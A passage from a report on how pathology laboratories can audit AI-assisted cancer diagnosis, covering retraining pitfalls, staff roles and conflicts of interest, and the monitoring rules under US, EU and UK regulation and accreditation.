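In the discordant cases, tissue that the AI classifies as suspicious is usually benign, and tissue it classifies as harmless is usually cancer. A model retrained only on these cases would tend to reverse its correct answers. The obvious solution is to include ordinary cases in the training data. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows how to weight cases to correct for how they were selected, but finds that with deep neural networks this correction can be useless or even harmful during training, and that giving the selected cases extra weight sometimes helps. The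 manufacturer therefore has some freedom in how it trains the model, but it should test the model on randomly chosen cases that it kept out of training.

If pathologists deferred to the AI, retraining it on their final diagnoses can pass its mistakes on to the next version. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, 2020) simulated this loop with intensive-care data and found that the false-positive rate rose. AUC was a misleading measure of the damage, and models updated on new data as it arrived were more vulnerable than models refitted on all the data. The paper proposes discarding labels that are probably wrong. A pathology laboratory with staged reads can do better by supplying blinded adjudications and the first diagnoses, made before pathologists saw the AI output, as labels.

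Retraining should also wait until someone knows the cause. Yousef and colleagues call it an option after the investigation, not an automatic response. In the invented case, retraining would have adapted the AI to a badly adjusted microtome. After any retraining, *PRIME 2.0* calls for repeating every test the model passed before its first use.

### Who does what

| Role | Responsibilities | Conflict of interest |
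|---|---|---|
| Laboratory director | Approves triggers, suspends the product, orders reviews of past patients | May have chosen the product, and answers for cost and speed |
| Auditors | Draw samples, run the checks, report triggers that fire | May be judging close colleagues |
| Pathologists | Record first diagnoses and reasons, correct reports | Have their own errors to defend |
| Vendor | Announces updates, supplies logs, investigates and repairs faults | Has a product to sell |

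If an audit signals that the AI should be switched off, the auditors should be able to report this to someone above the director, such as the hospital's patient safety lead, because the director may be reluctant to switch off a product that took two years to buy. Nobody who owns shares in the vendor or takes its fees should review cases where a pathologist's diagnosis differs from the product's output. A small department may have to borrow a reviewer from another hospital to follow this rule, because the person there who knows the software best is often the one who advised the vendor.

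*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of AI in endoscopy, advises hospitals to settle responsibility for adverse events when they buy a system. The contract should also set a deadline for the vendor to respond to a suspected fault. The vendor will often know the cause before anyone else, but it has a motive to blame the laboratory's slides. When the vendor says the problem is fixed, the laboratory should rerun its own reference set and check some recent cases before the director switches the product back on.

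## What regulators and accrediting bodies require

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires laboratories to compare their pathologists' diagnoses with AI outputs at set intervals. The rules require broader measures, such as quality control, accuracy checks and human oversight, and a laboratory can use a comparison audit to meet several of these requirements. Manufacturers have most of the duties to monitor a product after launch, but they usually don't see patients' final diagnoses.

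### Laboratory law in the United States

American laboratories must follow regulations based on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services enforces. These regulations apply to the laboratory, not the vendor, and their general quality rules don't mention AI.

Before a laboratory uses an FDA-cleared test on patients, it must verify that the test performs locally as the manufacturer claims. If the laboratory modifies the test, or the FDA never cleared it, the laboratory must establish the performance itself, which is more work. A laboratory might have to do this if it runs a prostate AI on a scanner that the AI's clearance doesn't cover. Albert goes further than the regulation in *CAP TODAY*, writing that laboratories need a full validation even for a purchased, FDA-cleared product.

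Once the test is in use, the laboratory's control procedures must catch immediate errors and track accuracy and precision over time. The regulation lists "variance in operator performance" among the possible causes of a change. That phrase was presumably meant for technicians and analysers, but a laboratory could reasonably cite it to justify auditing how pathologists use AI.

Two other CLIA rules specify how often laboratories must check their tests. A laboratory must verify the accuracy of tests not covered by federally required proficiency testing, such as tissue diagnosis, "at least twice annually". If it performs the same test by different methods or at different sites, it must also compare the results twice a year.

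The second rule probably doesn't apply to comparing pathologists with AI, although it sounds like it does. It covers methods that each produce a reportable result, and an assistive AI doesn't issue its own result. The rule fits better where a laboratory uses AI at one hospital and not at another.

Neither rule says how many cases to check, so a laboratory might comply with a sample too small to reveal a moderate fault.

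### The College's accreditation checklists

The College of American Pathologists is one of the organisations that the federal government has approved to inspect laboratories on its behalf. The College's inspectors use checklists that it updates every year, most recently in December 2025.

The checklists make the laboratory director responsible for validating or verifying every new test, instrument and method, and the College of American Pathologists says that this includes AI. The checklists are less explicit about monitoring. *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025), the College's announcement of the edition, lists key updates, none of which is about monitoring AI.

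Some of the changes affect AI indirectly. Newitt (2026) reports that the College rewrote its section on digital pathology partly to keep up with AI. The revised requirements address factors that can affect image quality, and an AI audit has to record these factors anyway. Newitt quotes the risk-management item, which the College so far uses only to collect data, as calling for "identification, control, and monitoring of risks throughout the laboratory". A laboratory could list over-reliance on AI as one of those risks and the audit as its way of monitoring it.

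Accreditation also covers pathologists. The 2024 edition added "new quality assessments for pathologists", according to the trade magazine Clinical Lab Products. An audit that separates first diagnoses from final ones could contribute to such an assessment, although the magazine's summary doesn't link these assessments to AI.

### What the FDA requires after clearance

The FDA regulates the product. After clearance, a manufacturer must investigate complaints, and it generally has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals must also report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

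An audit can trigger that duty. If a reviewer finds a cancer that both the pathologist and the AI missed, and the delay seriously harmed the patient, the hospital has to decide whether the software may have contributed. But like incident reporting, the duty begins only when somebody knows about the harm.

The FDA also lets manufacturers plan some software updates in advance. In its summary of the agency's final guidance, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a predetermined change control plan specifies the changes a manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly. A laboratory may therefore receive a different version of the AI under the same clearance, so it should ask the vendor whether such a plan exists and what it allows.

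FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) sought advice on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, including what should trigger a closer evaluation, how to balance expert review with automated monitoring, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time. A laboratory faces the same questions when it designs an audit. The document created no duties, however, and states that it "does not represent draft or final guidance".

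### The College's reply

The College of American Pathologists replied on 1 December 2025, the last day for comments. It proposed that AI follow the timetable for conventional laboratory tests. Its letter doesn't specify the equivalents for pathology AI, so the last column of the table gives the closest match.

| Check | How often | Closest match for pathology AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | At least daily when the test is in use | Control slide or image-quality check |
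| Calibration verification | Every six months | Rerun of a reference set |
| Proficiency testing, or another assessment of accuracy | At least twice a year | Outside slides, or an audit of the laboratory's own cases |

Calibration verification is the hardest of these requirements to apply to AI software. For a blood test, technicians check that the analyser correctly measures samples of known concentration from the bottom to the top of its range. Software that reports the percentage of stained cells has a similar scale, but software that labels a slide suspicious or not suspicious has no scale to check unless the vendor supplies its raw scores.

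The College of American Pathologists calls the timetable "appropriate for AI-enabled medical devices", but concedes in the same letter that it is "difficult to identify generalizable best practices" for monitoring AI in pathology. The timetable is therefore based on analogy, and the letter contains no evidence that these intervals catch AI faults in time. The timetable is still a sensible starting point because laboratories already have the staff and routines for it.

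The checks in the timetable evaluate the test more than the person using it. The FDA had asked how user interactions affect performance over time, and the College answered that AI tends to increase agreement among pathologists. The College didn't discuss whether pathologists' behavior changes as they get used to the software. A laboratory could follow the timetable without finding out that its pathologists had stopped questioning the AI.

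The letter also calls for vendors to publish detailed tables from their validation studies, showing how the experts and the AI performed on the same cases. Before it has any data of its own, a laboratory could use such a table to estimate how many disagreements to expect.

### What has happened since

The request has not yet led to a rule on monitoring. The FDA's main document is still its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, which covers monitoring after launch. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, said the centre planned to issue a final version. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if resources allow. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal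 year 2027. Even the final version will be addressed to manufacturers, and FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

The FDA (2026) came closer to describing an audit in a discussion paper on generative AI, published in August. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including "sample-based clinician review". If clinicians reviewed a random sample of a product's outputs, this would be much like re-reading agreed cases in a pathology audit.

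The FDA's paper covers only devices that depend on generative AI, so it would not apply to software that just marks or grades cancer. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the paper also "sets no current regulatory expectations". The FDA set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for comments. *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports more than 500 comments offering a wide variety of advice.

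### Professional guidance

Professional bodies can recommend more than regulators require, but their guidance on monitoring AI is still general. The College of American Pathologists' main document is *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024). It makes 15 recommendations, one of which is to keep monitoring a model's performance after it goes into use. It also covers how people interact with the software, how to train them and how to evaluate their competence.

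Hanna and colleagues wrote a concept paper, not a formal guideline. They note that pathology had no formal guidelines for verifying or validating AI systems, and they encourage studies with real-world data to support their proposals. Hanna told Albert in late 2025 that the field was close to having enough published studies for a guideline, but he warned that the studies might be hard to combine because they may test very different technology.

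The College is also writing a practical guide to implementing AI, from model development to monitoring. Albert reported that the College would submit the guide to its journal in 2026. The College's 2026 guideline on interpretive error supports case review in general but doesn't recommend using AI for it.

The Digital Pathology Association published its own statement, *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026), which also has 15 recommendations. Four of its 11 authors, including Hanna, worked on the College's paper too, so agreement between the two isn't quite independent support.

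The statement is mostly about validation before use. For daily work, it recommends quality control of the whole process, from slide to result. It mentions testing control specimens from time to time or in each batch, and leaves the method and pass mark to the laboratory. It doesn't set an interval for comparing pathologists' diagnoses with AI outputs.

Silberman and colleagues generally recommend that at least three pathologists set the reference diagnoses for testing an AI, because a single pathologist's habits can bias the result. They accept one pathologist for a laboratory's own validation, since few laboratories can spare three. That is practical for a one-off test but risky in a repeated audit, because if the one reviewer starts grading more severely, the AI will seem to have drifted.

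The statement also gives an example of acceptable agreement between the AI's results on two scanners: at least 95% of results in the same category, or a kappa above 0.8. On 1,000 biopsies, 95% agreement means that 50 results change with the scanner, while a kappa of 0.8 means that 96 do if the AI flags 40% of the biopsies on each scanner. Since the example laboratory usually has about 60 discordances per 1,000 cases, either number could overwhelm its audit. Silberman and colleagues do add that the measure and threshold depend on the task, and that riskier tasks need higher thresholds.

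Silberman and colleagues worry that pathologists may come to treat a tool meant for second reads as if it had done the first read. Their statement recommends that clinicians know each product's intended use and keep to it. It doesn't recommend a staged read, in which the pathologist locks in a diagnosis before seeing the AI output, though this would show whether clinicians follow the advice.

### The European Union

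European law currently puts nearly all monitoring duties on the manufacturer. Under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), software for diagnosing or staging cancer normally falls into class C, the second-highest risk class. The manufacturer must collect data on the product throughout its life and update its evidence through "post-market performance follow-up". One purpose of this follow-up is to identify possible systematic misuse, which could include pathologists relying on the software in ways the manufacturer never intended. For class C products, the manufacturer must also update a safety report at least once a year.

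These surveillance duties already cover older products still sold under the directive that the IVDR replaced. But they don't require a laboratory to audit a product it has bought. A manufacturer can ask customers for their discordant cases, but whether it gets them depends on the contract.

Hospitals that build their own AI must meet several additional conditions to use it without the usual product approval, including reviewing "experience gained from clinical use" and correcting any problems. Regularly comparing pathologists' diagnoses with the AI's outputs is an obvious way to do this review, although the regulation doesn't require that method.

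The AI Act will also add duties for laboratories. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under the device rules, as for class C diagnostics. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override the output and stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on it. The Act names this tendency as automation bias but doesn't require anyone to measure it.

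Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital or laboratory using the AI, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information to the manufacturer. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

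The manufacturer strongly influences what the laboratory must do through its instructions for the product. If the instructions call for comparing 100 biopsies with the AI output every quarter, a laboratory would have to treat that as part of its legal duty. If they only require users to report malfunctions, the laboratory could comply without comparing any diagnoses. A laboratory choosing a product should read the monitoring instructions before it signs the contract.

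The Act also requires deployers to keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months of logs is enough for a quarterly audit but not for tracing older errors.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Products already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

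The duties may also change before they start. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the medical device and diagnostics regulations. Under the proposal, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to these products, but the Commission could add AI requirements through the device rules. If the proposal becomes law as written, Article 26 might never apply to pathology laboratories. A laboratory buying AI now should plan for 2028 but not build its whole audit around the wording of Article 26.

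### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software under rules based on the older EU directive, while Northern Ireland follows the IVDR. Under post-market surveillance regulations that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, collect data on how their products perform and generally report serious incidents within 15 days. Like the European rules, these regulations leave it to manufacturers to get the data from laboratories.

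The MHRA has been looking at how to monitor AI in practice. It runs a trial scheme called the AI Airlock, where companies and regulators work through problems that existing rules don't handle well. One of the scheme's first products was FAMOS, the radiology service that tracked how often readers accepted the AI output. In September 2025 the agency also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Neither the scheme nor the commission creates a duty for laboratories.

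English health organisations have one binding standard of their own, DCB0160, which covers any health IT system that could affect patient safety. The organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and continue to manage risks after the system goes live. A hospital might log "pathologist accepts a wrong grade from the AI" as a hazard and use the audit to check whether its safeguards work. The standard doesn't specify how many cases to examine.

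Laboratories can also seek accreditation under ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses them. The law doesn't require accreditation, but the health service widely expects it. The standard requires laboratories to verify or validate their methods, run quality controls, take part in external assessment where it exists and monitor staff competence. If they use different methods for the same examination, they must have a procedure for checking that the results are comparable.

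ISO 15189 also requires internal audits "at planned intervals" to check whether the laboratory follows its own quality system. An assessor might accept a comparison of pathologists' diagnoses with AI outputs as evidence that a method still works, but the comparison wouldn't replace the internal audit.

The Royal College of Pathologists' 2018 best-practice recommendations for digital pathology explain how pathologists should check that they can diagnose safely from a screen, but they predate routine use of AI. In an article about a product register in the College's *Bulletin*, Matthews and Treanor argue that ongoing monitoring will be important, though the article is not College guidance. They also note that the government has promised to roll out validated AI diagnostic tools in 2027, which leaves little time to decide how laboratories should monitor them.

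### What the rules leave to the laboratory

The regimes share out the work differently, but in none of them is the comparison itself a general requirement.

| Regime | What binds the manufacturer | What binds the laboratory | Comparing pathologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law | Complaint handling, reports of serious harm | Verification, controls, accuracy checks twice a year; hospitals report serious harm | One way to comply |
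| College of American Pathologists accreditation | Nothing | Validation or verification, quality checks | One way to comply |
| EU law now | Surveillance, performance follow-up | Review of experience, for AI built in-house | One way to comply, for in-house AI only |
| EU AI Act, due August 2028 | Design for oversight, monitoring after launch | Trained overseers, monitoring, logs | Required only if the instructions call for it |
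| Great Britain | Surveillance, incident reports | Hazard management (England); ISO 15189 if accredited | One way to comply |

None of these regimes sets a sample size for auditing AI-assisted tissue diagnosis, or a discordance rate that should trigger an investigation. None requires a random re-read of cases where the pathologist and the AI agreed. The rules don't specify whether the pathologist or the AI reads a case first, although a product's labelling can. If a manufacturer sells its software as a second reader, a pathologist who opens the output before making a diagnosis is using the software outside its intended purpose.

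The largest gap is that, although several regimes require competent staff, none requires a laboratory to measure how often its pathologists abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI output. A laboratory could have a trained overseer, a validated product and a full set of control records without knowing how often this happens.

The American rules for cervical smears are much more precise. They require laboratories to re-read 10% of negative smears, compare each person's case reviews with the laboratory's overall statistics, and document the reasons for any discrepancy. A rule for AI could likewise require laboratories to have a fixed share of cases read without the AI and to keep separate figures for each pathologist. Each pathologist's own past results would be a better baseline than the laboratory's overall statistics.

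Until such a rule exists, each laboratory has to write its own, and inspectors may hold it to what it wrote. Common reasons for citations include not following a written procedure and changing a process without updating the document, according to a College of American Pathologists (2026) handout on the requirements that laboratories most often fail. A laboratory whose procedure requires re-reading 56 agreed cases every quarter could be cited for re-reading only 30, even though no regulation requires 56. The laboratory should choose a number it can meet even in a bad quarter and write the reason for that number into the procedure.
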